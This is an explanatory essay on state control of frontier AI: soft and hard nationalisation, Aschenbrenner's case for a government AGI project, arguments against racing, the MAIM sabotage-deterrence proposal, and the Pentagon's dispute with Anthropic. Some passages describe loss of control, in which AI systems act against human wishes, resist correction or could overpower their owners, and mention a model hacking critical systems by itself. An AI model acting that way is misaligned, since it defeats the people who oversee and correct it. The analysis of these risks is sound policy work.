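# State control of frontier AI: could governments take over its development, and what would follow for safety and power?

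## What would count as a state takeover of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a pseudonymous writer who did technical work at one of these companies for some years, counted three or four organisations at the frontier in early 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. There are so few because the work is so expensive. Training a frontier model takes huge, conspicuous data centres and a steady supply of the newest chips, which come from concentrated supply chains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance can therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

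The same concentration makes a state takeover conceivable. In a takeover, a government would make the decisions about these models that company executives make now. Governments have taken over banks, railways, coal mines and oil companies, some by purchase and some by seizure. There is no agreed threshold for how much control over AI would count as a takeover, partly because a government can direct a company without owning it, and owning shares does not always give it control.

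### What a government would have to secure

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models, is the part of an AI company most like a steelworks, because it is bulky and easy to find. jhallard estimates that a government could turn existing data centres over to a new user within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. But much of the compute belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon rather than to the developers whose models run on it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain of models, compute, applications and deployment that crosses borders and that no organisation holds in full. A government that seized one developer might still need its cloud provider's cooperation, or have to seize the provider too.

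Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. Weights are computer files, so they are easy to copy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that they can spread around the world within hours, which nuclear capability cannot. A government that takes a copy can therefore use the model but does not gain sole use of it. The model also becomes outdated quickly. In jhallard's scenario, the US military obtains a company's existing system on its own terms, and the system falls behind the frontier within a quarter.

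A government needs the company's staff to build the next model. Much of what they know has never been written down, so a new owner cannot confiscate it. jhallard points out that a government can install a new chief executive but cannot make researchers stay or try hard. Governments may need the staff less in future, since the companies are working to automate much of their own research.

Chips, weights and people matter to a government because they let it decide what to train, when to release it, and who may use it for what. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, June 2026) argues that the real question is who has custody, authority over release and the final right to decide, and that the word "nationalisation" can obscure this. That seems right, because a state can take over a decision without owning shares in the developer. An army that runs a model under the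 developer's terms of use is a customer, but if it can rewrite those terms over the developer's objection, it has taken over the decision about how the model may be used.

### The range of state control

Under required reporting, the company makes every decision and the government learns about some of them. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large compute clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development and notes that it was repealed.

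Under a rule that requires permission before release, the company chooses what to train, but the government decides whether anyone else can use it. China's registration system for generative AI is a current example, and Lawfare describes it as a gate that companies must pass to survive in the market. A government can also block use of a model after its release, even without a licensing system. In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

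In directed military and intelligence work, the government chooses the task and the terms, and the company keeps its civilian business. The US government used the Defense Production Act to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. Such an order overrides little of the company's judgement if it demands an existing model, but a great deal if it requires the company to train a new version with certain refusals removed. jhallard doubts that a government could properly specify such a version.

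Part-ownership gives the state a claim on profits and, depending on the type of share, some votes. In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, the largest chip investment listed in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The company's managers still decide what to build unless the state has enough votes to stop them.

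In a forced merger, the government decides who may build frontier AI and directs the single project that remains. No government has done this. The best-known description comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who predicted in 2024 that the United States would gather frontier research into a national effort like the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* places such a project at the extreme end of the range, and notes that a government could create one without buying any companies, because nobody else could train a frontier model if the government's own project monopolised the necessary compute. A state programme is less extreme, and means only that a government funds and directs a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists an independent government project and a public-private partnership as alternatives to nationalising the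 developers, and either could run alongside private competitors.

Full ownership puts every decision in the government's hands, at least on paper. The closest American precedent dates from 1946, when the new Atomic Energy Commission took control of the wartime bomb project's plants, laboratories, equipment and personnel. The analysis site OODA Loop retells this history as a warning. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies outright. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

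This order is only a rough guide to how much power the state has. A small non-voting shareholding gives a government far less control than the power to block releases does, even though ownership sounds more drastic.

### Nationalisation, hard and soft

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership, or of full command over it, to the state. In *The New Wave of Nationalization* (2026), a survey of the past century, the historian Nicholas Mulder distinguishes outright confiscation from takeovers with compensation, and also includes cases in which the state only forced a sale from one private owner to another. Takeovers can be temporary. Governments seized several large financial institutions after the 2008 crisis and sold most of them back. Mulder counts the present as the fourth great wave of nationalisation in a hundred years, with $239 billion to $544 billion of assets taken between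 2016 and 2026, so a government that nationalised an AI company would be part of a wider trend.

Soft nationalisation is state control over a company's important decisions while the company stays in private hands. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke popularised the term in AI policy in 2024, partly in response to Aschenbrenner. They thought a new Manhattan Project was a poor model of what the US government would do. The industry had taken more than a trillion dollars of private investment, its research teams were closely tied to other parts of some of the world's largest corporations, and American policymakers believed that private competition had produced the country's lead. A full takeover would put that lead at risk and meet legal and political resistance. Cheng and Katzke also argued that the government would rarely need one, because it could get what national security required by adding measures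 as its worries grew, with total nationalisation as a last resort.

They sorted the available measures into thirteen sets and arranged each from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the company. Shareholding ranges from a minority stake, through a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, to a complete buyout. Their scenarios show how the measures might combine. When foreign governments lure away American researchers, the US government responds with travel restrictions and liaisons. When China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, it adds security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. The government buys a company outright only in the last scenario, where a biotech start-up's model makes it easy to design lethal viruses.

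An early objection to the proposal was that it covered too much. Government contracts and reporting duties are routine in most regulated industries, including pharmaceuticals, which nobody describes as softly nationalised. Cheng and Katzke accepted this for many of the individual measures. A second early objection was that law and cost would deter only a moderately worried government from a full takeover, and that one convinced it faced a civilisation-altering technology would find a way around them. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials would take years to become that alarmed and would try milder measures in the meantime.

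The account has held up well as a forecast of those milder measures. The Cairo Review judged in June 2026 that soft nationalisation was "already underway" in the United States and that formal nationalisation was not close. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) goes further and says that the nationalisation of AI has begun, but it counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases. President Trump rejected outright the idea of nationalising the leading AI companies when TIME asked him about it, but in the same interview he did not rule out buying shares in them, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. The three disagree less than they appear to, since they use "nationalisation" to mean different things.

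A narrower and more useful test is whether the government can routinely overrule the company on training, release and use. If it can, it has taken over frontier AI at that company, whoever owns the shares. A reporting duty does not meet this test, and neither does a single emergency shutdown, though a shutdown shows that the government can overrule the company on one of the three decisions when it wants to.

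### Why ownership and control come apart

The government's Intel purchase gave it ownership but little control, since it received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Altman's proposal for the AI industry looks similar. He has floated the idea that each leading company give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, into a public fund with voting rights and board seats, as Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes it. Only Sanders's plan would give the public much say over what the companies do, although both would make it a part-owner.

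In *Automatic for the people?*, the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan raises the possibility that a government with a passive stake could enlarge it over time and use it to gain more control. He mentions Trump's remark that he "should have asked for more" of Intel.

A state can also own an institution without managing it. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, belongs to the US government, but a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell manages and operates it under contract, according to the acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026). The government keeps the final say over the mission and leaves daily management to the company. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* finds that governments have commonly sought authority over the strategic applications of technologies with both civilian and military uses, without needing to own the underlying science. If that pattern holds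 for AI, a takeover would be visible in contracts, security classifications and release decisions sooner than in company ownership.

### Three meanings of "government capture"

People who warn of "government capture" of AI may mean any of three things. The simplest is state control of the companies, which can range from release permits to full ownership. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects something like this. States have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and in *Locked Down* he sees no reason AI would be an exception.

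In the older sense of "capture", from the study of regulation, companies capture the state. Public ownership does not prevent this and can even help it happen. Kalash warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up. For a company heading towards an enormous valuation, giving the state a few per cent could cost less than facing a hostile regulator, so an apparent state acquisition may be a way for the company to gain protection. Kalash would therefore place any public shares in a separate fund, not controlled by the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

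A faction inside the state, such as a president's circle or an intelligence service, could also capture both the companies and the rest of the government. Leicht's *The Moonshot*, written during the June shutdown, describes an executive branch that acts on personal loyalties while Congress fails to act. In such a case, the state would control frontier AI in name, but the legislature and the courts would have no effective say in it.

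Reducing one kind of capture can worsen another. If a government moved oversight of AI from a commerce department with close ties to industry to a secret security agency, companies would lose some of their influence over the state, but the models would come under the officials whom legislators find hardest to monitor.

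## Why would a government want control?

The best-known argument for state control of frontier AI is based on national security. Aschenbrenner made it in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. The essays focus on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expected it to arrive soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

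The argument has three premises. First, superintelligence would give the state that holds it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Second, rival states will realise this and compete. Third, private companies are unfit to guard or command such a technology. Aschenbrenner concluded that the US government would have to take charge, and predicted that it would do so by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people wanted it to.

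### Would superintelligence decide a war?

*The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner's chapter on military power, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. A lead like that normally takes decades to build, but Aschenbrenner thinks a state with billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. If AI systems were rapidly improving their own successors, a lead of a few months might be enough.

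Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so the advantage would be decisive against them only if superintelligence could also defeat nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, through better sensors that find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

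The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that nuclear states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead quickly, or point out that a brilliant weapon design must still be procured and produced before an army can use it.

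Present evidence can't settle this dispute, but governments may act before it is settled. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar point about foreign governments, which might worry that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival. So a government could take control because it believes superintelligence would be decisive, even if that belief is false.

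### Do rivals see it the same way?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he saw a clear way for China to catch up. He thought it could already make good enough chips and could steal the algorithms. In the previous decade it had also added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected China's leaders to make an extraordinary effort once they recognised what was at stake.

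So far, talk of a race to superintelligence has come mostly from the American side. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In September 2026 the New York Times quoted President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right, an American crash programme could bring about the Chinese competition that its supporters use to justify it.

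### Why not leave it to the companies?

Aschenbrenner's main reason for government control, given in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, is the risk of theft. He thinks a company could not protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that had made stealing them its top priority. Adequate security would require extreme staff vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure government facilities and physical protection of data centres, and he believes only a state can provide all of these. He considers this reason sufficient by itself.

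His second concern is who would command superintelligence. He argues that if it is the most powerful weapon in existence, a chief executive should no more control it than own a nuclear arsenal. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have been tested over centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

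He also distrusts the companies on safety. Competition could push all of them to rush through the most dangerous period, when someone might need to delay a training run by three months on ambiguous evidence while a rival catches up. He is not confident that a government project would handle such choices competently, but he thinks leaving them to start-ups would be worse.

The argument about theft is the easiest to accept, but it supports less than he concludes from it. A government can vet a company's staff and guard its buildings without deciding what the company trains or releases. State control also does not guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the government-run Manhattan Project. Only the argument about command directly supports a takeover, and it depends on superintelligence being a weapon of that kind.

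### What Aschenbrenner predicted, and what happened

Aschenbrenner predicted a timeline for a government AGI project, which he called "The Project". By 2025 or 2026, AI would outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. At some point there would be frightening demonstrations, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn sombre and officials would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and they would have one by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, democracies would form a coalition, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

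He expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog, compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026. The technical forecasts did well. He predicted that models would soon master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The model he had in mind scored 60%, and by May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3%. He also foresaw that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would.

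Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did badly. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and there was no coalition of democracies. The White House invoked the Manhattan Project in its Genesis Mission order in November 2025, but the order directed the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI-assisted science and left the companies alone. Judging the forecasts as predictions of full nationalisation is somewhat too harsh, though, because Aschenbrenner thought defence contracting was more likely, and it did grow. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its Claude became the first AI model authorised for classified networks.

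Events in mid-2026 fitted his account better. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and the Cairo Review cites reports in June that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Security agencies had become involved because of an alarming capability, in about the year he named. But the executive order that followed only invited companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, and it rejected licensing. Even with the 18-day shutdown of two models that same month, these measures fall far short of a merged national project.

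Trade policy is stronger evidence against him. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the Trump administration scrapped a major rule on chip exports in May 2025, and that in December Trump announced Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% levy. If the government believed that a few months' lead would decide the world's future, it would hardly let China buy chips that could help close the gap. Washington seems to want AI for its security agencies but not to have accepted that superintelligence would be decisive. That could still change, since Aschenbrenner's later dates run to 2028.

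His forecast about spying is harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn of successful espionage. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 showed that algorithms also spread through published papers and reverse engineering, which guarding data centres would not prevent.

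### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke, one of the two writers behind the idea of soft nationalisation, also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which responds to the argument for a race. The paper accepts that argument's premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It then argues, for three reasons, that a state with these beliefs should not race.

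An American project to build superintelligence could lead to war. If it threatened to make their nuclear deterrents useless, China and Russia would see it as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, because a limited strike with cyberweapons or conventional missiles could look less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but the power use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Security good enough to stop rivals from stealing the research and keeping pace would also give them more reason to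 attack.

The next reason is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. A superintelligence could overpower every other army and AI system only if it improved so fast that rivals couldn't catch up. That speed would leave researchers the least time to check whether their methods of control still work. The damage would also be greatest in this case, because a system that could defeat any military could defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is both more likely and more harmful if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, though they take no view on how likely it is overall.

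Finally, a successful project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race would make the project more rushed and secretive, and so harder for a legislature to oversee.

The reply works well against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. It has less force against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, since that would give rivals less reason to risk a war. It also leaves open whether states that would all prefer restraint can achieve it. Aschenbrenner thinks they cannot, because any party to a treaty could break out of it and reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is the rational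 choice. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. If the United States considers both outcomes equally ruinous, it will build unless something brings the 20% down.

### The security dilemma in numbers

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. When one state tries to make itself safer, it makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds in turn until both are worse off. The table below illustrates this with hypothetical payoffs. Two states, A and B, each choose to pause or to race, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The values come from Katzke and Futerman, with the payoffs in the two unequal outcomes swapped to match the reasoning in their text.

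| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by pausing if B pauses (10 against 2) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both pause and one where both race, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause. Pausing is worth 10*p* to A, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because they put a high value on a mutual pause. If that were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 50% sure that B would pause.

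If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, racing becomes the better choice for both A and B, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to how Aschenbrenner sees the contest. The two sides of the debate disagree mainly about how much a lone winner would gain after the risks of war, accident and dictatorship are subtracted.

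Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller version of the game. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varied how far one state leads, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible. Both states pause when they fear catastrophe enough, and both race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe. Between these cases, the result may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, but they see signs that this room is growing as people become more afraid of losing control of AI.

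*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by comparing the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A state should strike only if the prize is worth more than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Leaving aside *I*, a nuclear strike that works half the time makes sense only if the prize is at least as great as the damage. If it works a tenth of the time, the prize must be at least nine times as great as the damage. The worse nuclear war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In the paper's model of the AGI race, this reason disappears. There is no second strike to fear. Waiting also does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because a rival may cause the same catastrophe anyway, so its size does not affect the decision.

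That conclusion holds only if one state's restraint has no effect on the overall danger. This is plausible if the rival is certain to go ahead, but much less plausible if the rival is racing mainly because it fears being left behind, as in the table.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states may restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject calls for the United States to seize a monopoly on superintelligence because rivals would sabotage the project. If every major power expects sabotage, none has much reason to start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as a description of a situation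 that may soon exist rather than a call to attack anyone.

A state could first threaten covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's model, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroying data centres or cutting off chip supplies by force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents from nuclear history, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the powers communicate, watch each other's projects, prepare means of sabotage and place data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

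Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so the state has to know how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it often will not know. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress could also come too suddenly for anyone to react. Many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch at once, and spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods. A state might then miss a real breakthrough or bomb a data centre that only ran consumer services. Worse, each government might strike early because it expected the other to.

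Better defences could also undermine the scheme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, fear confrontations worse than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clarity about the rules. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies the scheme's basic assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress in time.

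*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by returning to its starting premise. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it might develop weapons that made it overwhelmingly powerful, so its rivals have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. This is a persuasive account of why rivals would make such threats, but it does not show that the threats would be stable, which is mostly what the objections about detection dispute.

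*The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* change the purpose of state control but don't remove the case for it. A government cannot credibly promise a rival that nobody in its country is building superintelligence unless it can inspect its own companies and stop them. If their data centres are potential military targets, it will also want a say in where they are built and what they run. Both works give reasons against the merged crash programme that Aschenbrenner predicted, which would alarm a foreign government more than any other form of state control. It would also be the most vulnerable form, because a highly centralised project is easier to disable with a single attack, as Katzke and Futerman note.

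Even cautious controls can alarm a rival. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the placing of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments override national security. American analysts often assume that Chinese companies are already nationalised in practice. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers ways for the United States to reassure other countries, including diplomacy, writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, and hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Such reassurance has to be visible to foreigners, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants.

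### Events that could trigger a takeover

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards directing AI companies' work or taking the companies over. The most obvious is a model gaining a dangerous capability. It might find unknown software flaws on a large scale, make it much easier to engineer a pathogen, or pursue long research projects without human help. The pressure would be especially strong if the model's own developer said general release was unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The government would then mainly want to control who gets access to the model.

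Officials might also learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or be unable to evaluate it themselves. This is the easiest of the four to prevent. A company that reports early and lets government experts test its models makes a panicked intervention less likely. Mild oversight can therefore reduce the demand for a takeover, though it can also make a later one easier.

Military dependence on frontier AI can give a government a reason to want control even without a crisis. As armed forces come to rely on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics and early warning, they will want guaranteed access and the right to override a developer's refusals. Every new contract adds to that dependence, and a dispute over terms that the military would once have settled by changing suppliers becomes a national security problem.

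The last is a foreign breakthrough, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American lead. Aschenbrenner would add the discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI companies. Surprise alone does not seem to be enough. DeepSeek's R1 shocked Washington and the financial markets in January 2025, but no takeover followed, and the government loosened its chip controls within months. A breakthrough with a clear military use might have a different effect. A government that feared China's models would want its own companies to speed up, rather than slow down as it would if they had developed a dangerous capability at home.

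## How far has the US government already gone?

The US government runs no frontier AI company, but since 2023 it has tried several of the milder forms of control. It has demanded reports from developers, tried to dictate the terms on which the military uses a model, cut off access to two models, and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. These measures have not grown steadily stronger, since the most forceful one came in June 2026 and the accord that followed in September is not legally binding.

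### Reporting under Biden

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on them, including how they protected the model weights. Officials learned more about these models but gained no power to stop one. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But the government was still a customer of the developers, and its first serious conflict with one of them was over a contract.

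### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

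The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon's clause allowed the military to use the model for anything lawful, while Anthropic's terms allowed a supplier to forbid some lawful uses. The Pentagon's objection is understandable, since armed forces don't usually let a manufacturer decide which lawful uses of its equipment to permit. But the law on military AI is new, and a developer may see its own terms as the only firm limit on some uses.

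In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, which extended the demand to other suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the clause, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

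The Pentagon had also threatened that month to invoke the Defense Production Act. Invoking it would have moved the dispute to directed military work. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created "a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

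The threatened order under the Defense Production Act would have implied that the military could not do without Claude, while the designation implied almost the opposite, that the military could not safely keep it.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each law. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under that law and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. A permanent injunction still blocks this version of the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

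The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the main reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

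The majority also thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery. It found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before a designation, but treated this as harmless error. It concluded that the Pentagon made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

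This reasoning could affect other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude any supplier whose model might refuse a lawful instruction. Anthropic made much the same argument on 13 October, when it asked the court to reconsider. It said the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to practically every government contractor.

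On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the full court had announced a decision, Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

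In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. According to Mondaq, contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

The government gained less control than the language on both sides suggested. It wanted to rewrite a developer's terms of use, but the developer kept them and lost a customer. Other suppliers now know they may also lose business if they refuse the clause, so the government has applied pressure, but it has not taken control of the terms.

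### Voluntary access before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026, with its invitation to give officials 30 days' access to new models before release, was gentler.

It is hard to say whether the 2026 arrangement gave the government more or less control than Biden's order. It was voluntary, while the 2023 rules were compulsory, but it gave officials a chance to examine a model while its developer could still delay or change the release, and the earlier rules only gave them information. On paper, the arrangement falls between required reporting and permission before release, though it lacks the legal force of either.

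### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

Ten days later the government acted against a single company. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis published by Mondaq, describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce can send one without making a general rule, so no other developer had to comply.

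Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model. The letter also treated remote access as an export, so letting a foreigner type a question into Fable 5 could require a licence. The restriction covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

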